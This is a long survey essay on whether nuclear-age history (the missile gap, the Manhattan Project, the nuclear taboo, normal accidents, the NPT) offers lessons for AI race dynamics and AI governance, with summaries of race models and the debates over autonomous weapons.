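| Bomber gap, 1954–57 | The Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range bombers | It had about 30 of its new M-4 bombers in 1956 and built only 93 in all | The American fleet grew to more than 2,500 bombers |
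| Biological weapons, 1970s | The United States would cheat on the 1972 ban | President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969 | The Soviet Union cheated, and built the largest such programme in history |
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1945–49 | The Soviet Union would need about ten years | It needed four | American officials were too confident in their monopoly |

One commenter objected that the essay bases its advice on two cases of overestimation and only briefly discusses cases like the one in the last row. Belfield replied that the essay was a cautionary tale and made no claim about which error is more common. There is some reason to expect overestimates, since armed forces and their suppliers get more money when the enemy looks strong, but nobody in the exchange had counted how often each error occurred.

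### Belfield's advice to people working on AI

Belfield's fear is that well-meaning AI researchers will one day decide that a reckless or tyrannical rival has a real chance, perhaps more than 10%, of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and will then campaign for a national sprint. The likeliest version is an American project that sets out to beat a Chinese one. If the rival turned out not to be sprinting, the main result would be to bring a dangerous technology forward before anyone had made it safe. The essay gives three pieces of advice:

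1. Make sure you are actually in a race. Signs of a secret sprint might include researchers who stop publishing, large purchases of chips, and unusual government spending.
2. Be wary when people insist on secrecy. The 1961 missile estimate had a classification above Top Secret, which helped the myth survive, and the Air Force's view had prevailed over doubts in the Army and Navy.
3. Don't give up your power as an expert too easily. Governments could not have started or finished either sprint without scientists, who can refuse to campaign for a project or leave it.

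A reader objected to the third point, arguing that the physicists had used their power very effectively, but for a mistaken purpose. This fairly describes 1939 to 1942. It fits 1945 less well, because most of them stayed on after Germany's defeat and had little say in how the government used the bomb.

Belfield imagined a sprint as a government programme costing about $84 billion a year, or 0.4% of GDP, the same share as the Manhattan Project in its peak year. American companies now spend several times that on AI data centres each year. This spending did not require a government decision, so scientists can still leave, but they no longer have a single decision to oppose.

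Another commenter defended the atomic scientists' choice, arguing that people who don't know what an enemy is doing should weigh the possible outcomes, which in this case included a Nazi monopoly on the bomb. Belfield agrees that the scientists were arguably right at the time. The same reasoning gives a less clear answer for AI. An American bomb was unlikely to destroy America by accident, so starting early carried little direct danger for the United States. If hurried AI development might kill everyone, including the winner, then racing against an imaginary rival is a much more dangerous mistake.

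### Did scientists bring the bomb forward?

Belfield believes that the United States would not have rushed to build nuclear weapons without the scientists' advocacy, and that the scientists may have brought the weapons forward by a decade. The essay's subtitle calls Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt a tragedy. Szilard drafted the letter in August 1939, and Roosevelt received it in October. In the usual account, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Leo Szilard* repeats, it led to a government uranium committee and eventually to the Manhattan Project.

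The second half of that account is doubtful. Belfield's timeline describes the letter as advocating a Manhattan Project, but Einstein asked only for regular contact between the government and the physicists, a supply of uranium and help finding money for experiments. Alex Wellerstein told Grace that Alexander Sachs, the adviser who delivered the letter, already knew about fission and used the letter to get Roosevelt's attention. Wellerstein thinks that without the letter, a similar committee would have appeared elsewhere in the government, perhaps in the Navy. The committee paid for modest experiments, and by about 1941 the American view was that a bomb would probably be too difficult to build during the war. According to MIRI's summary, Grace's study also finds that the committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration.

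The real commitment followed the British MAUD report and Mark Oliphant's visit in 1941. Szilard said after the war that Congress ought to create a medal for "meddling foreigners" and give the first one to Oliphant. Historians of the project disagree more about Vannevar Bush. Wellerstein thinks Bush was probably the most important person in starting the project, because he took control of fission research away from the committee in 1941 and pushed for full production in late 1942. Ord lists him among the people who held the programme back. Both could be right, since Bush was sceptical until the British report changed his mind.

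Belfield's claim is therefore wrong about the letter but right about scientists in general. Frisch, Peierls, Oliphant and Ernest Lawrence were all scientists, and Frisch and Peierls's fear of a German bomb started the British work that later persuaded Washington. Yet Frisch and Peierls were outsiders. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, their refugee status kept them off the committee that examined their idea, although its chairman took them on as consultants. The calculation that a bomb was feasible moved the government much more than Einstein's warning that it might be.

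The estimate of a decade is weaker. Belfield argues that a peacetime government would have struggled to justify the expense. But the whole American programme cost only about 0.75 per cent of a single year's GDP, which a peacetime government could have spread over several years. The missile build-up, Belfield's other case, was a peacetime sprint. Without the scientists, the bomb would probably have come some years later, but we can't say how many.

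### Critics of the arms race label

Opponents of military AI helped to popularise the phrase "AI arms race". In 2015 prominent researchers warned in an open letter that such a race was "virtually inevitable" if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons. *Beyond The AI Arms Race* (Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding, 2018) reports that a Google search for the phrase gave fewer than 300 results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by late 2018.

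The simplest objection to the metaphor is that AI is not a weapon. Paul Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, compares it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which armies use but which matter far more in the rest of the economy. Heather Roff of Cambridge made a similar argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2019. Mecklin (2019), in *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*, quotes her as saying that competition in research and business across whole economies "is not really an arms race". Hatz finds that most scholars agree that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, though several think a broader technology race could include one in military AI.

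Scharre also applies a spending test that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979, under which military budgets in an arms race grow by more than 10% a year, compared with a normal 4% or 5%. In 2020 the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research, or 0.7% of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1% and described the rivalry as an "adoption competition", won by the military that learns to use AI best.

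This test doesn't settle much, because states can race hard for something that takes up only a small share of their military budgets. If the Pentagon had doubled its AI spending in a single year, its total budget would have grown by only 0.7%. By Ord's figures, the Manhattan Project took about 0.6% of American war spending, so it would not have shown up either. Scharre's numbers do show, however, that AI was not consuming military budgets as battleships did before 1914.

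Zwetsloot and his co-authors complained instead that people were exaggerating China's strength. They were reviewing *AI Superpowers*, in which the investor Kai-Fu Lee predicted that China would soon match or overtake the United States. Lee thought that most of the important discoveries in AI had been made and that data would now matter more than elite researchers, which favoured China, the "Saudi Arabia of data". The reviewers replied that data about Chinese shoppers is of little use for military planning, for example. They also thought Lee put too much faith in state plans. China's chip fund, supposedly worth $150 billion, had invested $12 billion in four years, while Samsung spent nearly $27 billion on its chip business in 2017 alone.

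The 2018 critics were right that research was far from finished, as language models soon showed. But Lee's forecast has held up better than his reasons for it. Chinese companies now trail the American leaders by only months, a much closer race than four missiles against forty. Anyone who took the 2018 criticism to mean that China was far behind would now be surprised.

Other critics worry about the effects of the language. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, accept that the race language reflects real changes, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China announcing that it wants to lead the world in AI. But they treat talk of a race as a separate danger, because it can encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, even if no one was racing to begin with. They suggest describing AI in ways that encourage cooperation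 instead. Roff similarly feared that governments that think in military terms will adopt policies that escalate the rivalry.

Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", which the political scientist Robert Jervis used for situations in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure. Two armies might each automate more of their decisions for fear that the other's machines will react faster, until neither side can control the fighting. Armies might also deploy AI before testing it properly. Scharre compares this to the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft that the Pentagon rushed to meet a funding deadline, even though no foreign rival was about to field a better one. The Pentagon ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, and in April 2000 that effect caused a crash that killed 19 people.

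### The case that the rivalry is real

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018 under former Google chief Eric Schmidt, rejected the relaxed view. Its 2021 final report warned that China could overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within a decade. The National Interest's *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* makes the same case and calls AI an existential priority for the Chinese Communist Party. Some critics of the metaphor accept much of this. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*, agree with the commission about China's progress but want a mix of competition and cooperation. Chris Demchak, writing in the same issue of the Bulletin as Roff, also disliked the label but thought China's rise as an authoritarian technological power threatened free expression and democracy abroad.

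Scharre's comparison of AI with industrialisation is a better argument for the commission's view than for calm. Between 1830 and 1890, income per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose by only 7% in Russia. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land. None of this was an arms race in Wallace's sense, yet the countries that fell behind lost a great deal. A state can reasonably fear similar losses from falling behind in AI without believing that anyone is stockpiling it.

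The alarmists' specific predictions have a mixed record. In 2017 Schmidt predicted that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. The first two dates have passed and American companies still lead. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, said China's advances should be a "Sputnik moment" for the United States. The original Sputnik moment led to useful spending on science and education, but it also fed the mistaken belief in a "missile gap" that favoured the Soviet Union.

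### The strategic plateau

The benefits of racing may also differ between nuclear weapons and AI. A nuclear state has a secure second strike when it could absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker, usually with missiles on submarines, which an enemy can't easily find. Extra weapons can matter enormously before a state reaches that point, which is why the missile gap was so frightening, but they add little afterward. In the late 1960s the Pentagon estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads would destroy 76% of Soviet industry, and that 800 would destroy 77%.

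Early writers on AI did not expect such a plateau. Shulman and Armstrong thought even a short lead could become decisive, and Bostrom feared that a lead could become permanent. On this view, a state can never safely decide that it has enough and stop, and finishing second may gain it nothing.

The contrast is real but easy to overstate. Despite the nuclear plateau, the superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads, partly in the hope of destroying each other's missiles before launch. AI may also have undiscovered plateaus, and being second matters much less if rivals can copy each other within months. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects essays with differing views on whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more hands. AI could also remove the nuclear plateau if it helped one side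 locate the other's submarines and mobile missiles.

Katja Grace goes further and doubts that rushing is in a developer's own interest. In a classic arms race, each side would like to get ahead, and a side that refuses to race loses. In a 2023 essay for Time, Grace argues that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. The right choice depends on how much safer a slower pace would be, how bad it is to come second, and whether one developer's precautions protect everyone. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace 2026) again argues that people who are clearly racing may still be wrong to want the prize.

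To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that rushing raises a developer's chance of finishing first from 50% to 80%, but also raises the risk that AI kills everyone from 10% to 40%. If the developer cares only about winning and surviving, rushing gives it a 48% chance of both (0.8 × 0.6), against 45% for going slowly (0.5 × 0.9). But if it thinks a rival's safe success is worth even a tenth as much as its own, going slowly is slightly better. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on how much worse it would be for the rival to succeed.

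### Models of unsafe racing

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models this dependence. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, and its AI is safe with probability *s*. A team scores 1 if its own AI wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is the level of enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

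If two teams both know that the leader is ahead by *d*, and the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − *d*. Overtaking is worthwhile if *s* − *d* is more than *s*(1 − *e*), the value of letting the leader win when enmity is *e*. This is true whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader can choose safety of at most *d*/*e* without giving the other team a reason to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and total enmity (*e* = 1), the risk of disaster is 70%. The risk falls to 40% if enmity is 0.5, and the leader can be completely safe if enmity is 0.3 or below. If the teams are exactly level and at all hostile, neither can choose any safety without giving the other a reason to overtake it.

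In this model, knowing a rival's progress adds to the danger because a team that is only just behind can see how little safety it has to give up to win. Belfield wants better intelligence about rivals, which seems to contradict this result, but Belfield is asking whether there is another team at all, while the model assumes that every team is racing. Learning that nobody else is racing removes the reason to cut corners, although learning that a rival is just behind may give a team that reason.

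*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds time to the analysis. Two states gain knowledge at an uncertain rate, and in each period they choose whether to use the technology or wait until they understand it better. A more powerful version of the technology is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. Unlike in Stafford and Trager's model of technology sharing from the same year, the rivals cannot make a deal.

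In this model, a close race is sometimes safer. When enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to win even by taking risks, the laggard holds back, and the danger rises if it catches up. When enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it takes risks to win, and the danger falls if it draws level. Stafford and colleagues compare this second laggard to a runner who is slightly behind and can win only by cutting the corner. More enmity never makes the race safer. They expect that Britain would not take big risks to beat the United States to a new weapon, but that Russia might.

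They also find that safety research can increase the total risk, because making a powerful version somewhat less dangerous may lead a state to use it instead of a weaker one. Past a certain point, further safety improvements always reduce the risk. That point comes sooner when the rivals are bitter enemies, because they would have used the dangerous version anyway. *To regulate or not* (2019) finds that the effect of regulation also depends on the circumstances. If the race can be won soon, developers who ignore safety win and society is harmed, so regulation helps. If winning will take a long time, it is better under some conditions to encourage developers to take more risks.

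These models are useful for finding out which assumptions matter. For example, all of them include a large prize for finishing first, and if AI has no finish line, much of the pressure to cut corners disappears. Governments cannot use the models to judge how dangerous the present rivalry is, because nobody can measure enmity or the trade-off between speed and safety.

### Race language in 2025 and 2026

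American government policy treats AI as a race with a finish line. In one of his first acts in 2025, President Trump issued an order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and in July his administration published an action plan called "Winning the AI Race". *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, criticises it for treating AI as a contest that a single country can win.

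Officials and executives have used the race to argue for opposite policies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said that the United States needs chip export controls to win, according to Fortune (2026). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, cited the need to win as a reason to sell advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. Senator Ted Cruz argued against regulation by saying that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this pattern the "Regulation Sacrifice". Business leaders have also promoted the idea of a race. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement with the message "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How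 Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025, calling the race between the United States and China largely a fiction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage arguing that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, that people in China mostly do not describe AI this way, and that the real race to AGI is among American companies. It also cites evidence that Beijing takes the rivalry seriously, including a trillion-yuan investment announced by the Bank of China and advice to Chinese AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. This evidence doesn't refute Ó hÉigeartaigh, because a government can compete hard in AI without racing to build AGI. But Chinese models are only months behind, so this distinction does little to reassure American planners.

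*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race takes hold. Contributors to a Cambridge University collection, described in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, also fear that the arms race narrative will become self-fulfilling. In the missile gap, Washington's false belief that the Soviet Union was ahead sped up a real American build-up, and the Soviet Union began a large one of its own a few years later. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) proposes a technological disarmament pact between the United States and China because both would feel more secure, but predicts that the attempt to regulate AI will fail.

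## The nuclear taboo

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and many scholars credit this partly to the nuclear taboo, a norm against using such weapons. A norm doesn't require inspectors or an inventory of uranium, which makes it an attractive model for governing a technology as hard to inspect as AI.

### How the taboo formed

In the 1950s many American officials expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept their use as soon as people could get hold of them. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (2005) explains why this did not happen. She defines the taboo as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. It consists of a belief that such use would be wrong, so non-use alone does not prove it exists. It is also a bright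 line, which using even one small nuclear weapon would cross. The taboo is not a law. In 1996 the World Court found that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but could not decide whether it would be unlawful for a state whose survival was at stake.

Hiroshima did not create the nuclear taboo, and shortly after the war about 86% of Americans approved of the atomic bombings. People could have come to see the atomic bomb as a larger conventional bomb, or as something like poison gas, which armies had used in the First World War but held back in the Second. General Groves and the War Department played down radiation sickness, apparently because they feared the comparison with gas. Truman was more troubled by the bomb than his reputation suggests. The day after Nagasaki, he ordered a halt to atomic bombing, telling his cabinet that killing another 100,000 people was too horrible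 to think about. He later kept the bombs in civilian hands. In 1948, a UN commission grouped atomic, chemical and biological weapons in a new category, "weapons of mass destruction".

Mass opposition to nuclear weapons emerged in the 1950s. Some of it served Soviet interests, such as the communist-led World Peace Council's 1950 petition, which 500 million people signed. After the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954, scientists, churches, students and housewives in North America, Western Europe and Japan protested because they feared fallout. They persuaded much of the public to think of nuclear weapons as poisons as well as explosives.

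The Eisenhower administration resisted the taboo. In October 1953, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council, "Somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo." That month the government adopted a policy of treating nuclear weapons like other munitions. Over the next few years Dulles argued in public that small nuclear weapons need not cause vast destruction. The campaign had failed by the end of the decade. Eisenhower remarked in 1958 that the new thermonuclear weapons were not as powerful as world opinion. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended testing that year and banned tests in the atmosphere in 1963. After the Cuban missile crisis, a series of arms control agreements strengthened the view that nuclear weapons were for deterrence only.

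Tannenwald attributes the taboo to public pressure, states' efforts to discredit their rivals' weapons, restraint by individual leaders, and habit, since each year without nuclear use made the next use harder to justify. The American government resisted much of this, so the taboo was not simply a rule that the powerful made for their own convenience.

### Morality or prudence

To show that the taboo restrained anyone, Tannenwald needs cases in which fear of retaliation was weak. Tannenwald's earlier article *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999) compares the bombing of Japan with the wars in Korea, Vietnam and the Persian Gulf, in which the United States did not use nuclear weapons. It calls deterrence a "wrong or incomplete" explanation of non-use. North Vietnam and Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and during the Korean War the United States had far more than the Soviet Union. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms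 and Deterrence*, reach the same conclusion about chemical weapons.

Dulles's remark is some of the best evidence, because he did not share the belief and was speaking in private. It shows that the administration felt constrained by other people's moral views, but not that the men in the room thought using the bomb was wrong.

Other scholars explain non-use by prudence. The political scientist T. V. Paul prefers the term "tradition of non-use", and argues that leaders keep the tradition because breaking it would damage their reputation and set a precedent. Müller and Wunderlich (2020) accept that decision-makers have internalised a strong informal norm, but note that scholars disagree about whether it rests on morality or reputation. Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, explain that even a state fighting a non-nuclear enemy has selfish reasons to hold back. The enemy's nuclear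 ally might retaliate, or other states might feel freer to use nuclear weapons in later crises. In the Korean War, the United States also had few good targets, and American planners wanted to save their bombs for a war in Europe.

The two explanations usually predict the same behaviour. They would predict different behaviour if a leader could gain a great deal from a nuclear strike without fear of retaliation or of setting a precedent, but no case since 1945 has met those conditions. Korea and Vietnam show that deterrence by a nuclear enemy cannot be the whole explanation, but they do not show whether leaders held back out of conscience or concern for reputation.

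The difference affects how long restraint will last. Goddard and Larkin consider accurate, low-yield nuclear weapons that might kill few civilians. If people object to anything nuclear, they will object to these weapons too, but if they object to the slaughter of civilians, their objection will weaken as the weapons improve, which is what Dulles was counting on.

### What the public will accept

Survey experiments suggest that the American public's objection to using nuclear weapons is fairly weak. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine that the government had found an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory and could destroy it with conventional or nuclear missiles. Groups of respondents read different estimates of each strike's chance of success, but the same expected number of civilian deaths. Among those told that both strikes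 had a 90% chance, about 19% preferred the nuclear strike. Among those told that the conventional strike's chance was only 45%, about 51% did.

Sagan and Valentino used a harsher scenario in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). In it, the United States is at war with Iran and can either continue a ground invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers or try to force a surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on a city, which would kill 100,000 civilians. About 56% of respondents preferred the bomb. When the civilian toll rose to two million, about 48% still preferred it, and nearly 60% said they would approve if the president ordered it.

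According to Goddard and Larkin, later work found similar attitudes in Britain, France and Israel. People prefer conventional weapons when all else is equal, and their support for nuclear strikes falls as civilian deaths rise. But the results depend on how researchers ask. When Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated one of the experiments with added questions about ethics and international law, they found that norms against attacking civilians had a significant effect. Support for nuclear use also falls when respondents learn about its disadvantages.

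These experiments tell respondents what a strike will achieve, which no president can know for certain, and respondents do not have to give the order. Reid Pauly's study of Cold War wargames, which Goddard and Larkin cite, found that the officials and experts who played them worried about both retaliation and a reputation for warmongering. Still, the experiments are a problem for Tannenwald's account, in which public opinion restrained leaders who did not share the taboo. Polls since the mid-1950s have shown that most Americans oppose using nuclear weapons first, but the experiments suggest that many would change their minds during a war in which Americans were dying.

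### Maas on norms and proliferation

Maas, then a doctoral fellow in Copenhagen and a research affiliate of GovAI, drew three lessons from nuclear history in the 2019 article on military AI. They concern norms, accidents, and the ability of organised experts to start arms control. The first is that norms can slow or counter the spread of a weapon once states have built them into institutions. Export controls make a bomb harder to get, but a norm can make a government stop wanting one, because it comes to associate the bomb with outlaw states rather than prestige.

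The record gives this some support. President Kennedy feared that some twenty states would have nuclear weapons by the mid-1970s. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) counted eight, and today there are nine. Carnegie also found that, since the NPT came into force, more states had given up nuclear weapons programmes than had begun them. South Africa gave up bombs it had built itself. The German research institute SWP (2026) judges that since 1970 states have largely upheld the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons.

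But many of these states had other reasons to abstain. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University's centre for nuclear disarmament, cites research showing that a state is much less likely to seek a bomb if an ally has promised to defend it. It also reports that the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, has indicated that Poland might consider getting nuclear weapons. If the norm had changed what Poland wanted, security worries should not have revived the idea so easily. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the NPT in its early years to a white picket fence, since France, China and several states with active weapons programmes stayed outside. The norm probably mattered most to undecided governments, by giving them a respectable reason to stop.

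Changing what states want would be harder with AI than with nuclear weapons, because an army may use much the same AI to plan its deliveries and to choose its targets. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that states want arms control when a weapon seems more horrible than useful, and that an agreement must also be feasible. Most military AI looks useful, and much of it does not look horrible.

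### Normal accidents and human control

Maas's lesson about accidents is more pessimistic. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory of "normal accidents" after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. These accidents are "normal" in the sense that they are built into the system, though they may be rare. They are likely when a system is both complex, so that its parts affect one another in ways operators cannot see, and tightly coupled, so that with no slack between parts, a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. American nuclear forces met both conditions. Their warning satellites, airborne bombers and command posts depended on one another so closely that small faults or mistakes could grow into major false alarms.

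Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argues that many AI systems may be even more prone to "normal accidents" than nuclear power or aviation. Nobody can fully predict how a neural network will behave, or test it in every situation it might meet. Maas also cites an estimate that ordinary software has 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code. Operators may not recognise near misses, and so fail to learn from them. Adding safety devices can make accidents more likely, because each device is another part that can fail and people take more risks when they feel protected. In war, rivalry pushes both sides to act faster and test less. Maas warns of a "flash war", in which opposing systems react to each other and escalate a conflict, much as trading algorithms have crashed stock markets.

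Diplomats and campaigners often respond to such worries by asking for "meaningful human control", which usually means that a person must make or approve the decision to attack. The 2019 article calls this largely inadequate for military AI, and the 2018 paper explains how it can fail. A person watching the system may be too slow to intervene, and if the system is opaque, cannot tell whether its advice is sound. People who have seen a machine be right many times also get used to agreeing with it. In the Iraq war of 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries mistook friendly aircraft for enemies and shot them down, although human operators were nominally in control.

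Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini extend the argument to software that only advises. They argue that officers can lose real influence over a decision while keeping formal authority over it when time is short and the system is opaque. One of their examples is nuclear early warning.

Human judgement has also prevented disasters. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were approaching, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. He had a few minutes to think, and he had reason to doubt the system because a real attack was very unlikely to begin with only five missiles. Maas accepts that human checks can limit the effects of errors when a decision can wait, as with prison sentences. A rule that requires human control would therefore be stronger if it also required that people have enough time and information to judge whether the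 machine is wrong.

*Machine Failing* (2024) challenges the idea that such accidents are inevitable. It examines four military cases, including the Patriot shootings and an American warship's downing of an Iranian airliner, and finds that the software's developers and buyers had set its users up to fail. Better procurement might therefore prevent many accidents that look normal in Perrow's sense. But the finding also casts doubt on human control as a safeguard, because users inherit the mistakes of those who built and bought the system.

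### What a taboo on AI could forbid

A nuclear explosion is a single, unmistakable act that instruments can detect from across the world. A taboo on AI could apply to building a system, deploying it or using it in a particular way, and each would be harder to observe.

| Forbidden act | Example | Nearest nuclear norm | How a state could break it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Training a model above some level of ability | The ban on most states acquiring bombs | Outsiders can see a large data centre, but not what its model can do |
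| Deploying | Giving an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons | Limits on deployed missiles | A software update can turn a permitted system into a forbidden one |
| A given use | Letting a machine choose and kill a person | The taboo on nuclear use | The strike looks the same whether a person or a machine chose the target |

The nuclear taboo itself is the model for the last row only. It never stopped the nuclear powers from building weapons or preparing to use them. If AI could cause a catastrophe during development, as Shulman and Armstrong feared, a taboo on use would come too late. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), points instead to the stigma that states institutionalised through the NPT, and calls for global frameworks that morally discourage dangerous AI development. The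 test bans are another possible model, since they forbid something that happens before a weapon is used. But developers can test AI models in private, whereas nuclear tests are conspicuous.

Whether an AI model is "too capable" is a matter of degree, and no line between acceptable and forbidden models is as obvious as the one between conventional and nuclear weapons. John Foster Dulles tried to blur that line by arguing that small nuclear bombs were like large conventional ones, and he failed partly because the word "nuclear" marked such a clear place to stop. A ban on giving machines authority over nuclear launches comes closer to that clarity, because people can understand the rule without knowing how the machine works.

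### Norms without a Hiroshima

Zaidi and Dafoe thought the lack of a visible disaster would make AI harder to control, whereas the world had seen the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki before it discussed the Baruch Plan. Hatz finds the same contrast between disagreement about AI risk and a unified response to Hiroshima in several later works.

According to Tannenwald's history, most Americans approved of the bombing of Hiroshima, and later protests were mainly about fallout from nuclear tests. The tests destroyed no cities, but they left radioactive strontium in milk. Scientists and campaigners had to explain the danger while governments suppressed information about it. Hiroshima made the bomb's power obvious, but it took another decade of argument to make the weapon shameful. An AI accident less destructive than Hiroshima could therefore start a norm if people understood its cause. Understanding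 the cause may be the harder part, because people can easily mistake an AI failure for a software fault or an operator's error.

States have sometimes banned weapons before seeing what they do in war. In 1868 they renounced explosive bullets, which had not yet come into wide use. In 1995 they banned blinding lasers, which campaigners had compared to chemical weapons. Neither ban deprived armies of much military advantage. In 1899 states also agreed not to drop bombs from balloons, but only for five years, and most did not ratify the ban's renewal. By the end of the First World War all the main belligerents had bombed enemy cities. These cases suggest that a weapon's military value can matter more to a ban's success than whether anyone has seen the weapon's effects.

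### The campaign against autonomous weapons

The most sustained attempt to create a taboo on AI concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wants to ban them, and states have discussed them at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, argued for an early ban.

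The campaign against autonomous weapons borrowed less from nuclear history than from the successful movements against landmines and cluster munitions. Those movements stigmatised weapons that cannot tell soldiers from civilians, and opponents of autonomous weapons often make the same complaint. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, warn that this argument implies the weapons are acceptable if machines learn to make the distinction. Precise nuclear weapons pose the same problem for a norm based on civilian deaths. Rosert and Sauer would put human dignity first, because they hold that a machine should not decide to kill a person, however accurate it is.

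They also doubt that the landmine model fits. A treaty can define landmines and armies can destroy them, whereas autonomy is a feature that many different weapons can have. IFSH's *How (not) to stop the killer robots* summarises their conclusion that states cannot ban autonomous weapons as a category and should require meaningful human control over the critical steps in choosing and attacking targets.

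Rosert and Sauer therefore recommend human control, the safeguard that Maas calls inadequate. They and Maas disagree less than it seems, because they are concerned with different dangers. Requiring human control can protect dignity and make somebody responsible for each attack, even if it does little to prevent accidents. Maas's objection would apply to a treaty that promised safety through human control alone.

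Armies can also create norms by what they do. The European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* describes the research of Ingvild Bode, who argues that military practice often settles what counts as normal long before diplomats discuss a technology. Armies used landmines for decades before states made treaties about them. The habit of not using nuclear weapons strengthened the taboo against them, but every year of routine AI targeting makes a later prohibition harder.

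Current American policy pushes in that direction. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that the 2025 National Security Strategy promises American dominance in autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to remove bureaucratic barriers to using AI, including AI agents for tasks from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution". Anthropic tried to keep its model out of autonomous weapons, which led to its dispute with the Pentagon. This suggests that some developers hold a norm that their government rejects.

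### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States and China agreed on one narrow norm in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* treats this as a sign of shared concern about inadvertent war. It also mentions the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which sixty countries have endorsed. Neither is a treaty or provides for inspection. SIPRI's *Advancing Governance at the Nexus* (2025) finds no governance framework devoted solely to AI in nuclear weapons. States have discussed the subject only as part of wider efforts, such as a paper that Britain, France and the United States submitted to an NPT conference in 2022.

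Both presidents probably gave up little by making the agreement. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that armed forces are not handing nuclear decisions to AI, and that authoritarian leaders are especially reluctant to give that power to anyone or anything else. In China, only Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, can order a launch. The statement is therefore weak evidence that states will give up military AI they want. It could still matter later if the promise becomes an obligation, as non-use did.

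Stricter rules would require better political conditions. AMC Insights argues that verified arms control has required mutual trust at a time when both sides felt vulnerable, and that this opportunity has passed. New START, for example, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

The 2024 statement also leaves out much of what worried Maas. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the information a president would base that decision on. A president who orders a launch because an AI system has mistakenly reported an attack would still be keeping the promise.

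## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA

Unlike the nuclear taboo, the effort to keep more states from getting nuclear weapons depends heavily on inspectors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) sets the rules, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that states follow them. Shortly before 2023, AI researchers borrowed from both. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager modeled the treaty's bargain mathematically, and the law professor Simon Chesterman designed an agency for AI based on the IAEA.

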